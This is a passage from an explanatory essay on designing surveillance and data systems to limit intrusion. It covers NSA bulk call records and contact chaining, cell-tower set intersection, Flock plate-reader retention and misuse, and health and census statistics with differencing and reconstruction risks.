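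**No retention of uploads.** DHS could delete each state's list, and SSA's replies, once it had answered the state. Deletion matters more because, as Reichmann describes, the DHS agency that runs SAVE also has a separate "data lake" of tax, employment, medical and biometric records, and a stored voter roll could be linked to it. DHS would lose information it evidently values, since Sauer told the justices that DHS uses SSA's information to update its own records. Keeping government files current may be a legitimate purpose, but it is different from answering a state's question about a voter.

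Deletion would also make mistakes harder to investigate. A wrongly flagged voter might want to know which record was wrong, so the state could keep each contacted voter's result until any dispute is over. To measure the error rate, DHS would need only each state's counts of voters checked, voters flagged by SAVE, and flagged voters who turned out to be citizens.

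## Telephone records: when an investigation needs everyone's data

An investigator who has one terrorism suspect's phone number and wants to find unknown associates doesn't know in advance whose records to look for, unlike a state that runs its voter roll through SAVE. Any phone in the country might belong to an associate, and the call that links it to the suspect may be years old. This is the main argument for letting a government hold everyone's call records. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers communications intelligence for the United States, held them from 2001 to 2015, then tried leaving them with the phone companies.

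### How the Section 215 programme worked

The NSA began collecting Americans' call records in October 2001 on President Bush's authority. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, approved the collection under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a provision that let the FBI demand business records relevant to an investigation. The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The fullest official account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism measures.

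Every day, phone companies sent the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records showed the two numbers, date, time and duration of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA deleted them after five years. An analyst could start a search only from an approved number, called a seed. To approve a seed, one of 22 officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a terrorist organisation named in the court's orders.

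The analyst then followed calls outward from the seed, a method called *contact chaining*. Numbers that had been in contact with the seed were one *hop* away, their contacts were two hops away, and the contacts of those contacts were three hops away. The search had to stop at three hops.

The NSA did not always follow the suspicion rule. In early 2009 the government admitted to the court that the agency had been comparing incoming records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard. The NSA later set its software to refuse searches from unapproved seeds, but this control was only a setting, and the database still contained everyone's call records. The board found no significant intentional misuse in the programme's history and attributed the breaches to its complexity and size.

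### How many people the hops reach

If every phone has *c* contacts and no two phones share any, hop *h* reaches c^h new phones. The board's example uses 75 contacts, and the other rows show how much the number of phones reached depends on that guess.

| Contacts per phone | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 27,000 |
| 75 | 75 | 5,625 | 421,875 |
| 150 | 150 | 22,500 | 3,375,000 |

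A suspect's friends also call one another, so real contacts overlap, which lowers the count. A number that many people call, such as a bank's helpline, raises the count sharply because the next hop takes in thousands of the bank's customers. The NSA's technicians could remove such high-volume numbers before analysts saw the records.

In 2012 the court also let the NSA run the chains automatically from all approved seeds and keep the results in a repository called the corporate store. The suspicion rule did not apply to searches of the store, so analysts could search it using any number, provided they had a valid foreign intelligence purpose. They could also combine it with other data, and the court's orders did not require a log of the searches. The NSA used just under 300 seeds that year. The board calculated that if each phone had 75 contacts, the store would contain records involving more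 than 120 million numbers. The real figure must have been smaller because contacts overlap, but the suspicion rule still protected far fewer people than it seemed to.

In February 2014, at President Obama's request, the court cut the chains to two hops and took over approving seeds. In the board's example, that would reduce the reach of 300 seeds to fewer than 1.7 million numbers.

### What holding everything adds

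With all the records in one place, a search takes moments. Otherwise the FBI has to send each phone company a subpoena or a national security letter, a demand for records that needs no judge's approval, and then piece the answers together. That can take days or longer. The database also held five years of records, while federal rules require companies to keep call records for only 18 months. Some keep them much longer, and one reportedly has records going back 26 years.

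The third advantage is breadth, which the board explained with an example. Suspect A sometimes calls B, and nothing about the calls looks unusual. B also calls C, whom the NSA is already watching. An investigator who could see only A's calls would have no grounds to request B's, and would not learn that B connects two suspects. Even an investigator who had grounds might be too busy to follow up every contact.

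This is a good argument for automatic access to a second hop. It does not settle who should hold the records, because the phone companies could follow the same links and send only the results.

### What the American reviews found

The government gave the board twelve cases in which it said the programme had contributed to a success. In five, the records indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. In seven, they added or confirmed details about people the government already knew of, and the FBI had nearly always obtained the same information some other way. The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation involving a threat to the United States. It recommended ending the programme, though two of its five members dissented.

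The best-known case was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, and the FBI used a national security letter to identify the sender, Najibullah Zazi. The call records later supplied a previously unknown number for one of Zazi's accomplices, Adis Medunjanin. But neither the database's speed nor its five years of records helped, because the FBI already knew about Medunjanin and did not arrest him until four months after the plot collapsed.

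The programme arguably identified an unknown suspect only once. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between a number in Somalia it associated with the militant group al-Shabaab and a number in San Diego. The San Diego number belonged to Basaaly Moalin, whom the FBI had investigated years earlier. Moalin and three others were convicted in 2013 of sending money to the group. The board thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because his number had also come up in other open investigations. In 2020 a federal appeals court read the classified record and wrote that the impression officials had given of the programme's importance to the case did not match that record.

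Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA was listening to the calls but did not know where they came from. The board pointed out that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies which of their customers had called it.

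Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there is never a fire. Past cases cannot refute that argument, but the board noted that the programme had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempted airliner bombing on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed Times Square car bomb.

A year later, a panel of scientists and engineers helped answer President Obama's question of whether software could let intelligence agencies collect information on chosen targets instead of in bulk. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection, mainly because later events can make old records interesting. When a country unexpectedly tests a nuclear weapon, for example, analysts want to know what its scientists were doing in earlier years, when nobody had reason to target them.

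The panel did see room for better targeting and tighter control of what agencies had already collected. According to R&D World's *Surveillance* (2015), it recommended automated systems that isolate the data, restrict the queries analysts can make and audit how they use the results. Because the government would still hold the data, a later government could remove these controls.

The two American reviews are compatible, because a capability can be impossible to replace and still be of little use. The panel asked whether anything could replace bulk collection, while the board asked what one bulk programme had achieved.

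### Why a British review found bulk records useful

In August 2016 David Anderson, then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reported to Parliament on four bulk powers in a new surveillance bill. *U.K.: Bulk Powers for MI5, MI6 and GCHQ* (blog.cyberwar.nl, 2016) introduces his review. One of the powers, bulk acquisition, lets the intelligence agencies obtain communications records from phone and internet companies, much as the NSA did under Section 215.

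Anderson's team had access to secret files and studied about 60 cases. They found a proven operational case for bulk acquisition, which they considered crucial for countering terrorism, espionage and weapons proliferation. In some cases the records had helped the agencies disrupt attacks and had almost certainly saved lives. The team concluded that requests about individual people could not achieve the same results with existing technology, and that the alternatives were often more intrusive.

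Part of the disagreement with the American board comes from how the two countries used the data. The NSA could search its records only for terrorism and passed its leads to the FBI, which was gathering call records of its own, so the FBI was bound to have much of the information already. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, searched bulk records directly in its own investigations. It made 20,042 applications to search them in 2015, according to the commissioner who oversaw interception. The NSA's figure of 300 counts seeds rather than applications, so the two numbers are only loosely comparable, but MI5 clearly used its records routinely.

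The reviews also applied different tests. The board asked whether the programme had achieved anything that less intrusive means could not, and whether any such benefit outweighed the harm to privacy. Anderson's remit was to judge whether the agencies had an operational need for the powers, not whether the powers were proportionate or desirable. A tool that saves an investigator several days will usually pass Anderson's test but may fail the board's.

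It is harder to say how much of the gap reflects real differences in value. Both reviews relied on examples the agencies chose. The board described four of its twelve cases in enough detail for outsiders to follow its reasoning, but much of Anderson's evidence remains secret. Still, his findings make it difficult to generalise from the American programme's poor record to bulk call records everywhere.

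### Leaving the records with the phone companies

Under the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, the NSA stopped its bulk collection of telephone records that November. The phone companies now kept the records. The NSA had to persuade the court that it had reasonable suspicion about a specific number before the companies would send that number's call records. The NSA could then send back the numbers that had been in contact with it, known as the first hop, and receive their records too. An order could run for up to 180 days, with new records arriving daily.

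This removed the government's ability to look up anyone it liked, but it still received an enormous amount of data, according to the annual transparency reports of the Director of National Intelligence:

| Year | Targets | Call records received | Records per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42 | 151 million | 3.6 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 534 million | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 11 | 434 million | 39.5 million |

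These totals include text messages and duplicates, since two companies may each report the same call. The count of distinct phone numbers and other identifiers is more informative, and for 2018 it was about 19.4 million, or 1.8 million per target. At 75 contacts per phone, two hops would have reached fewer than 6,000 per target. Most people have far too few contacts to explain the difference, so the chains probably ran through some very busy numbers. A builder could have reduced the total considerably by having the companies stop a chain at any number with more than, say, 500 contacts and report only that they had stopped there.

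In 2018 the NSA announced that, under the new arrangement, some companies had been sending it records it had no authority to receive. It could not separate these from the records it was allowed to have, so in May it began deleting everything it had collected under the programme since 2015. It suspended the programme in early 2019. That summer the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the NSA had done so because of the programme's limited value, its cost, and problems with legal compliance and data quality.

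The oversight board reported in February 2020 that the programme had cost about 100 million dollars and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. After receiving one, the FBI looked into a person and took no further action, and the other led it to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

The narrower design probably gave up little, because the board judged that the full database had also produced very little. This result therefore does not prove that targeted access fails or that the NSA needed the full database. By then suspects could also use encrypted messaging apps, whose calls do not appear in phone companies' billing records.

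### Finding the phone that was at every robbery

Sometimes investigators don't have even one phone number to start from. Around 2010, the FBI was looking for two bank robbers in rural Arizona and Colorado, nicknamed the High Country Bandits. It obtained lists of every phone that had connected to cell towers near several of the banks around the time of the robberies, some 150,000 numbers in all. By comparing the lists, the FBI found a phone that had been near the banks around the times they were robbed, and it arrested the owner, who was one of the robbers. The FBI still had the numbers of nearly 150,000 other people.

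Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, asked whether the FBI could have found that phone without seeing the rest. Their answer uses private set intersection and divides the work among several bodies, which might be the police, a court and an independent overseer:

1. The phone company encrypts the numbers on each tower's list so that it takes all the bodies together to decrypt them. The encryption is random, so the same phone looks different on each list and nobody can yet compare them.
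2. The first body removes its own layer of random encryption, scrambles every entry with a secret key, shuffles the list and passes it on. The others do the same in turn.
3. Every entry has now gone through all the keys. A phone that was near three robberies appears on three lists as the same meaningless string, so the bodies can count the matches.
4. If there are few enough matches to satisfy the warrant, the bodies unscramble those entries and leave the others alone. Any of them can refuse.

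The scrambling has to give the same result whatever order the bodies work in. Raising a number to a secret power and keeping the remainder after division by a prime has this property, because (x^a)^b and (x^b)^a are both x^(ab). Take the number 5, the prime 23, and the keys 3 and 7. Key 3 turns 5 into 10, which key 7 then turns into 14. In the other order, 5 becomes 17 and then 14. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, which makes it practically impossible to work backwards without the keys.

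Splitting the keys is essential because there are at most 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers. An agency that held all the keys could scramble every number and look up each result in the lists.

The first version took just under two hours to process 150,000 phones. Segal (2016) reports in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* that an improved version took about ten minutes, a negligible delay in an investigation that lasts weeks. The same work describes private contact chaining, in which phone companies follow the links from a suspect for three hops and return the numbers in encrypted form. Investigators can then check them against another list, such as the phones near a crime scene, and learn only the matches. A three-hop search that yielded 27,000 encrypted numbers took less than two minutes.

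The method would have protected nearly all the bystanders in the bandits case, but it has limits:

- It finds only exact matches. A robber who switched off the phone at one bank would drop out, unless the investigators asked for phones present at most of the robberies, which would require a different calculation and sweep in more people.
- Some matches will be innocent. A delivery driver or a police officer might have been near every bank.
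- If all the bodies work together, they can decrypt everything. The protection lasts only as long as at least one of them is willing to say no.
- The lists must come straight from the phone company. If the police could add a journalist's number to two of three lists, a match would tell them that the journalist had been at the third place.
- An analyst can't browse the data for ideas, and has to know what to ask before seeing any of it.

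Private set intersection works the same way whether the location is a bank or a place of worship. A warrant for phones present at each of three demonstrations would go through the same steps and would probably reveal the organisers. A cap on the number of matches would not help much, because there are usually only a few organisers. The method removes the capacity to keep and reuse bystanders' data, but whoever approves the warrant still decides which searches are allowed.

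### Which questions are really about everyone

Most of what the Section 215 programme did could start from a phone number the government already had. This includes finding a suspect's contacts, learning who called a safe house and confirming that a foreign plot had no American connection. Phone companies can answer such questions from their own records. If investigators have several places or groups to compare instead of a number, private set intersection is often enough.

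Questions about the past are harder, because if someone first comes under suspicion today, investigators can find out whom they called three years ago only if somebody kept the records. Since no one knew then who would become a suspect, the records have to cover everyone. The National Research Council made this point, and cryptography can't remove the need for those records. But the phone companies could keep them instead of the government. Someone must then choose how long to keep them. Eighteen months of records would have covered many investigations, and each additional year helps with fewer of them while adding to what a future government could demand.

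The other bulk function is searching for a pattern without a starting point, such as phones that are switched on only for a single call. This requires a computer to examine everyone's calls. The NSA said it made no such searches of the Section 215 database, so the programme's record offers little evidence of how well they work. They would face the same problem as checks on whole voter rolls. A pattern that wrongly matched one phone in 10,000 would produce 30,000 false matches among 300 million phones, so few of the flagged phones would belong to terrorists.

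### The legal position

The board concluded that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Its main reason was that the law only allowed the government to obtain records relevant to an investigation, and if everyone's calls are relevant, that requirement excludes nothing. A federal appeals court in New York reached the same conclusion in May 2015, as did the court that heard Moalin's appeal in 2020, though it left his conviction in place.

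Congress let the expanded powers of Section 215 lapse in March 2020, including the authority for the successor programme, and did not restore them when it next revised surveillance law in 2024. Investigators can still obtain a suspect's call records with subpoenas, court orders and national security letters. The FREEDOM Act requires the letters to name a specific person, account or device. These limits do not stop agencies from buying personal data from commercial brokers and using AI models to help analyse it.

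Britain took the opposite course and gave bulk acquisition an explicit legal basis in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister must issue the warrant and a judicial commissioner must approve it before the companies hand over the data.

In October 2020, after Britain had left the EU, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the older British practice in a case brought by the campaign group Privacy International. It held that EU law does not let a state require companies to send everyone's traffic and location data to its intelligence agencies, even for national security. In a separate judgment the same day, the Court allowed governments to order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time. The country must face a serious threat to its security that is real and either present or foreseeable, and a court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

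## Number-plate cameras: deleting what does not match or keeping it

A number-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle and turns the picture of its plate into text. Phone companies keep some call records for billing, whatever a government decides, but nobody has a record of which cars passed a street corner until someone puts a camera there. Whoever builds a reader therefore also decides whether that record will exist. British engineers first developed the technology in the mid-1970s for terrorism investigations, and American police now use it widely, according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026).

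### What an alert needs

Suppose the specification is "alert police when a wanted car passes". The system needs a list of wanted plates, a way to compare each passing plate with the list, and an alert when one matches. Police can load the list onto the reader, so that nothing leaves the device unless a plate matches. If a plate doesn't match, the reader can delete it within seconds, because the specification covers only wanted cars.

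Biometric Update's *Flock’s nationwide surveillance network faces mounting scrutiny* describes how hackers got hold of a camera made by Flock Safety, the largest American supplier, and found from its logs that it had observed about 50,200 vehicles in roughly 21 days. To show how much the deletion period matters, the table applies that rate to several periods, including state limits from Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*.

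| Deletion after | Where it applies | Sightings one camera would hold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | New Hampshire | 5 |
| 7 days | Flock's default for new police customers | 16,700 |
| 21 days | Connecticut, Maine, Virginia, Washington | 50,200 |
| 30 days | Flock's previous default | 71,700 |
| 180 days | Nebraska | 430,000 |

### What a store adds

Like a store of call records, a store of sightings lets police look back after a crime. They can find out which cars were near a shooting, or where a car they already suspect has been.

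Flock estimates that its cameras helped with more than 1 million investigations in 2025. Dallas police told their city council that the cameras had helped solve 14 murders in 2026, according to Police1's *Why cities are rethinking ALPRs*. Police also used the cameras to search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University, according to AP's *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network*.

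Most of this evidence comes from the seller and its customers, and "helped" could mean anything from identifying a killer to confirming what detectives already knew. STL.News' *Missouri's New Rules Place Limits on Data Retention* (2026) notes that nobody has published a statewide comparison of the cameras' costs and results in Missouri. When the American oversight board examined each claimed success of the telephone programme, it confirmed few of them. Plate searches probably have a better record, since a car can be almost the only lead police have in a street crime, but we can't tell how much better from the published figures.

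A stored sighting can also mislead investigators. Lindsey Isaacs spent 13 days in jail after Florida investigators used a Flock image in their inquiry into a fatal crash. The camera had correctly recorded Isaacs's car several miles from the crash. Prosecutors declined to charge Isaacs and later charged another driver.

Police rarely seem to need old records. Flock says that roughly 90 percent of searches are for data collected within the past week, according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. Cutting retention from 30 days to seven removes 77 percent of the stored sightings and affects about a tenth of searches. Those searches might include some of the most serious cases, so the figure supports a short default retention period with a way to preserve specific records.

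### Match and delete in German law

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court first ruled on plate readers in March 2008. According to the court's *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008), a scan doesn't interfere with a driver's right to control their personal data if the system checks the plate promptly, finds no match, and deletes it at once without anyone being able to trace it to a person.

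The two states' laws failed anyway, because they didn't specify what the scanning was for. They let police compare plates with "tracing files", whose contents could change at any time and might include people under police observation. Police could have used a system meant for finding stolen cars to track someone's travels without changing the cameras.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) concerned Bavaria, where police already used match and delete:

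1. The reader records the plate, place, date, time and direction of travel.
2. It compares the plate with a separate list, which in practice contains only plates relevant to that operation.
3. If there is no match, the system deletes the record automatically and without undue delay.
4. If there is a match, an officer compares the image with the entry on the list, and deletes everything if the reader has misread the plate.

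This time the Federal Constitutional Court held, by five votes to two, that scanning interferes with every driver's rights, even if the plate doesn't match and the system deletes it immediately. The majority reasoned that the search works only because it includes everyone, and that drivers may continue unhindered only if the police find nothing against them. Immediate deletion makes the interference less serious.

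So police need a specific reason for scanning and an aim of at least considerable importance, and they may not scan everywhere. They must also limit the list to plates that fit the purpose. The court accepted plate readers at checkpoints that police had good grounds to set up and in searches clearly connected to the border. It gave Bavaria until the end of 2019 to fix its law.

The ruling on lists matters because deletion doesn't protect anyone whose plate is on the list. Bavaria's law let police compare plates with lists for enforcing immigration law. In *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Maass (2026) reported on police "hotlists" used in this way in the United States. An official could also add the plates of protest organisers, and saved alerts would show where they had driven.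 Bavaria barred police from combining sightings into a profile of someone's movements, except for people under observation.

### New Hampshire's three minutes

The New Hampshire General Court's *Chapter 335* (2007) prohibited plate readers, but since 2016 the state has allowed them under certain conditions. *Number Plate Scanning Device* (2016) defines a reader as a device mounted on a vehicle and operated by an officer, which rules out a network of cameras on poles.

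The main provision, *Use of Number Plate Scanning Devices Regulated*, forbids police from recording plate readings or transmitting them anywhere. The system must permanently destroy each reading within three minutes. Police may keep a reading until the case is over if it led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or identified a vehicle in a missing-person or wanted broadcast. The device must not be able to photograph the people in the car. A match alone is not grounds for a stop, and the attorney general can inspect any reader.

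The law is less strict about the list, which may include the plates of people suspected of crimes or motor vehicle violations. That could cover a great many drivers. Police also can't check which cars were near a shooting an hour earlier, although an officer can drive a plate reader around the area right after a crime.

These rules were due to expire on 1 January 2027. *HB1059* (2026), which the governor signed on 28 May, cancels the expiry, according to the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1059 (2026) Detail* (2026). Volunteer mappers have found 13 Flock cameras in New Hampshire, about one per 100,000 residents, compared with 80 per 100,000 in Georgia. Vermont and Maine also have very few, so the deletion rule may not be the only reason for New Hampshire's low number.

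### Flock's shared store

Flock, founded in 2017, says it has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states. They record each vehicle's plate and appearance, and where and when it was seen. The customer, usually a police department, owns the data and decides how long to keep it and who else may search it.

In practice, many customers share their data widely. De Boer's *Only a Third of Flock's Surveillance Cameras Appear in Public Agency Records* reports Pew's findings on agencies that publish details of their use. The median agency had 12 cameras and kept data for 30 days. Among agencies that disclosed their sharing, the median gave access to 217 other organisations. A town that buys a dozen cameras to catch burglars can therefore become part of a system that tracks cars across the country.

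Boston tried to avoid this when it began a trial of about 45 cameras in April 2025. Its contract required outside sharing to be off, and Flock confirmed that it was. Three days later, police discovered that an error by the company had made the city's data visible to other agencies. Boston hasn't established whether anyone viewed the data.

Some officers have run searches for federal immigration authorities, even in places that restrict such cooperation. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments assist Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which can include sharing Flock data. A city that bought the cameras to find stolen cars, and whose law limits help to ICE, never chose to use them for deportation, though a supporter of deportation might see that use as legitimate.

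*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites 2025 reporting on other contested searches. A Texas officer searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion, and police used the network to watch protesters and activists.

Officers have also used it for personal reasons. The Washington Post found nearly 50 instances of police charged with or accused of unauthorised use, many involving partners, former partners or relatives. In September 2026, Indiana prosecutors charged an Indianapolis officer. According to court records, he had made more than 4,400 searches in 20 months, or roughly seven a day, about his wife, a man he suspected she was seeing and one of her friends.

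### What search logs can catch

Flock's logs of who searched for what helped expose several of these officers. Logging works best when someone later has a reason to look at a particular officer. It is less effective as a routine check because an auditor has to judge each search by the reason the officer gave.

Sania and colleagues compared Flock with five other AI systems: facial recognition vans in Britain, a welfare fraud model in Amsterdam, Israel's Lavender targeting system, a policing platform in China's Xinjiang region, and payment by face on the Moscow metro. They followed each through ten stages, from the original idea through purchase and testing to oversight, and looked for features that could help a government repress people. They found such features in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected them to depend on the type of government. Moscow, for example, introduced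 its system to make paying fares easier, and by 2022 its use had led to 141 residents being detained over protests.

In Flock's case, they found that officers had to state a purpose for each search but often used language too vague for an effective audit. They based this on earlier investigations, not their own analysis of the logs. Pew's figures also support this, since "investigation" or a related term was the most common reason, given in 19 percent of searches with a recorded reason.

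Sania and colleagues advise developers to assume that a government may repurpose a system after deployment, and to build in technical resistance to misuse. They argue that rules for users aren't enough because users can ignore them. The Flock cases support this advice, but the study can't show how often governments repurpose systems or which technical safeguards work. It covers six very different systems, chosen partly because enough information about them was public in English, and details of their design and testing were often missing. The researchers looked for features that enable repression and left features that might prevent it for later work. They examined most of their sources in July and August 2025, a year before Flock changed its safeguards.

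### Flock's changes and new state laws

On 13 August 2026 Flock announced several changes, and its chief executive, Garrett Langley, said many would become mandatory by 1 January:

- The recommended retention period fell from 30 days to seven. "Evidence Mode" preserves data for longer when a search is tied to a case number.
- Officers must enter a case code before searching, and the system flags emergency overrides for review.
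- Software looks for abnormal searches and locks the user out until the department has reviewed them.
- A customer can choose which types of offence outside agencies may search its data for, which would let it block immigration searches.

Langley said the offence filter would let communities use the system in line with their own values. Flock denies selling customers' data or giving federal agencies secret access.

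The shorter retention period reduces the system's capacity for abuse more than the other changes do, but existing customers can keep their old settings, according to IPM's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). The ACLU wants a 48-hour retention limit and warns that Evidence Mode could preserve a lot of location data if a search is enough to trigger it. An officer who looked someone up under any case number might then cause that person's records to be kept longer.

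Preventing misuse also depends heavily on police departments checking their own officers. At a Senate hearing in September, Senator Josh Hawley said Flock had acknowledged that it "conducts very little oversight of client searches". Two other senators asked why the company had replaced written reasons for searches with general offence categories, and what would stop an officer from picking a false one.

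States have mostly responded with deadlines for deletion and lists of permitted uses. Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia passed laws in 2025, while California's governor vetoed a bill, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025). In 2026 Washington limited police use of the cameras to cases involving felonies, gross misdemeanours, stolen vehicles, arrest warrants, and missing or endangered people, according to Ban the Cams' *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026). Washington also requires deletion within 21 days, as does Connecticut's law, in force since October. A November order by Missouri's governor sets a 30-day deadline for deletion and requires a case number or a documented justification for each search.

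Rhode Island's voluntary rules, published in October, bar immigration searches and require deletion within 30 days. But NEPM's *Rhode Island has new rules for Flock cameras* (2026) notes that the rules allow searches for "information gathering" and "ensuring the safety of the public", terms that the local ACLU says cover almost any reason. By contrast, an auditor can check a search against Washington's list.

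### What it takes to defeat each control

These controls differ greatly in how much work an operator would have to do to get around them.

| Control | How an operator could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Written reason | Type "investigation" |
| Offence category or case code | Pick a false category, or enter the code of another case |
| Block on outside agencies | Change a setting, or ask an officer with access to run the search |
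| Seven-day default | Choose a longer period, or tie the search to a case |
| Deletion deadline in law | Break the law or get it changed, then change a setting |
| List limited to one purpose | Add other plates to the list |
| Deletion inside the reader, with nothing transmitted | Rebuild the readers, then wait for new records to accumulate |

A case code is better than a written reason because someone can look it up. As in the benefits example, the computer should also check that the case is open and assigned to the officer entering it. The officer could still enter one of their own open cases that has nothing to do with the plate.

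Only the last control protects journeys that people have already made. A new government could order Flock's customers to hand over their stored data and see the past week or month of journeys, but New Hampshire's plate readers would hold almost no records. That protection is weaker if the three-minute limit is only a software setting. To make it last, a builder would leave out the storage and the transmitter, so that keeping records longer would require new equipment.

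A police force that needs to search after a crime can't use this design, but it could separate two kinds of search. A search for every vehicle that passed one camera in the hour around a shooting would return about 100, at the rate in the hacked camera's logs. A search for one plate returns a driver's movements across every camera the officer can access, which a jealous husband could use to track his wife. The system could allow the first kind with a verified case code and require a judge's order for the second, with an emergency route for kidnappings. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, which litigates over plate readers, wants judges to decide, through warrants, whom police may search for and when.

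As with the phone lists from cell towers, even the first kind of search could be used to identify everyone who drove to a protest or an abortion clinic. Deleting the records after a set period would not prevent this if the period were long enough for investigating a shooting.

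## Censuses and health research: statistics without individual records

Unlike a police search of camera records for a particular car, a census or a study of vaccine safety produces statistics, so the people using the results don't need to see anyone's record. The EU Court of Justice reasoned in much this way in the Huber case, ruling that producing statistics can't justify storing named records. But someone still has to hold individual records to do the counting. To find out whether people with diabetes were more likely to die of Covid, a computer has to link each patient's diagnosis to the same patient's death certificate. Whoever builds the system has to decide who may see the records and how much the statistics may reveal about individuals.

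### Sending the question to the data

OpenSAFELY is a system for research on English health records, developed during the pandemic by a team that includes the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute. Health researchers have often worked from a copy of patients' records with the names removed, and every copy can leak. With OpenSAFELY the records stay where they are:

1. A researcher applies to NHS England, which runs the health service, and states a purpose. A public list shows each approved project and who leads it.
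2. The researcher writes the analysis code using dummy data, which are invented records laid out like the real ones.
3. The code runs on the real records, inside the systems of the companies that already store them for family doctors (GPs).
4. The researcher sees only the results, and trained staff check these before release.
5. A public log shows every run and the code behind it.

The records include diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, which OpenSAFELY links to hospital visits and death certificates. According to Pulse, a magazine for GPs, the service covers all practices in England that use the TPP or Optum record system, but leaves out patients who have formally objected to their practice sharing data. Clifton Rise Family Practice's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service* tells patients that a practice with legitimate concerns can also switch off access.

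The University of Oxford reports that researchers used OpenSAFELY to track vaccine coverage across nearly 58 million records, revealing gaps in uptake by ethnicity and deprivation. More than 30 organisations have used it, and it has led to over 100 published papers. Researchers can therefore study most of a country's population without reading any patient's file. But a researcher who gets a strange result can't open the odd records to see what went wrong, and dummy data won't contain the same oddities.

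Until recently, researchers could use OpenSAFELY only to study Covid. In July 2025 the health secretary issued legal directions for a pilot covering other diseases until 31 March 2027, according to NHS England's *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (2025). The oversight board's January 2026 meeting notes (OpenSAFELY, 2026) mention reduced demand while the service was still limited to Covid. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced in February that researchers could apply to study any non-Covid topic, and the first application window closed on 30 April.

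This is literally function creep, since the service began as an emergency measure. But the government announced the change, and researchers still get only counts, rates and other statistics about groups. The design protects patients from researchers more than from the state, because GPs' suppliers held the records before OpenSAFELY existed, and a later government could try to obtain them without going through OpenSAFELY.

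### How two totals can reveal one person

Suppose a health service releases only counts, and none below 10 (the *minimum cell size*). Someone asks how many patients at a practice have had treatment for alcohol dependence and learns that 47 have. They then ask for the same count excluding women aged 52 in one postcode, and get 46. If the practice has only one patient who fits that description, she has had the treatment. Both counts were well above the minimum, so the rule did not block them. Subtracting one count from another to learn about an individual is called a *differencing attack*.

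Rounding to the nearest 5 would hide her here, because 47 and 46 both become 45. But if the true counts were 48 and 47, the answers would be 50 and 45, which would expose her. An attacker who can add people of known status to the question can keep adding them until the two counts round to different numbers.

Blanking out small counts has a similar weakness. If a table shows 40 cases in a town, 22 in the north, 15 in the centre and a blank for the south, anyone can work out that the south had 3. The agency has to blank out a second figure, then check every other table that might reveal either one.

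OpenSAFELY's log helps here, since code that singles out 52-year-old women in one postcode would look suspicious. It helps less if two legitimate studies publish totals for slightly different groups and an outsider subtracts one total from the other to learn about the few people who make up the difference.

### Rebuilding the 2010 census

A census publishes so many tables that an attacker can combine them like equations to work out details about individuals. For a census block, the smallest area in American census tables, with three residents, the tables might show an average age of 40, a median age of 36, and two women whose average age is 49. The three ages add up to 120 and the women's to 98, so the man is 22. The median is therefore the younger woman's age, which makes her 36 and the other woman 62.

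The US Census Bureau tested whether individual records could be rebuilt from its published 2010 results. Its team used 34 sets of published tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Abowd, 2023, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*). In 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people, every record was exactly right.

These records have no names. An attacker could add them by finding someone of the same age and sex on the same block in another list, and would then learn that person's race and ethnicity. Using commercial databases, the Bureau claimed matches for 138 million people and confirmed 52 million, or 17 percent of the population. It also tested a worst case in which the attacker already has the names and addresses from the confidential census file. *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the Census motivation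 for using differential privacy* (2021) reports that this produced 238 million matches, and that roughly 180 million of them, or 58 percent of the population, were correct.

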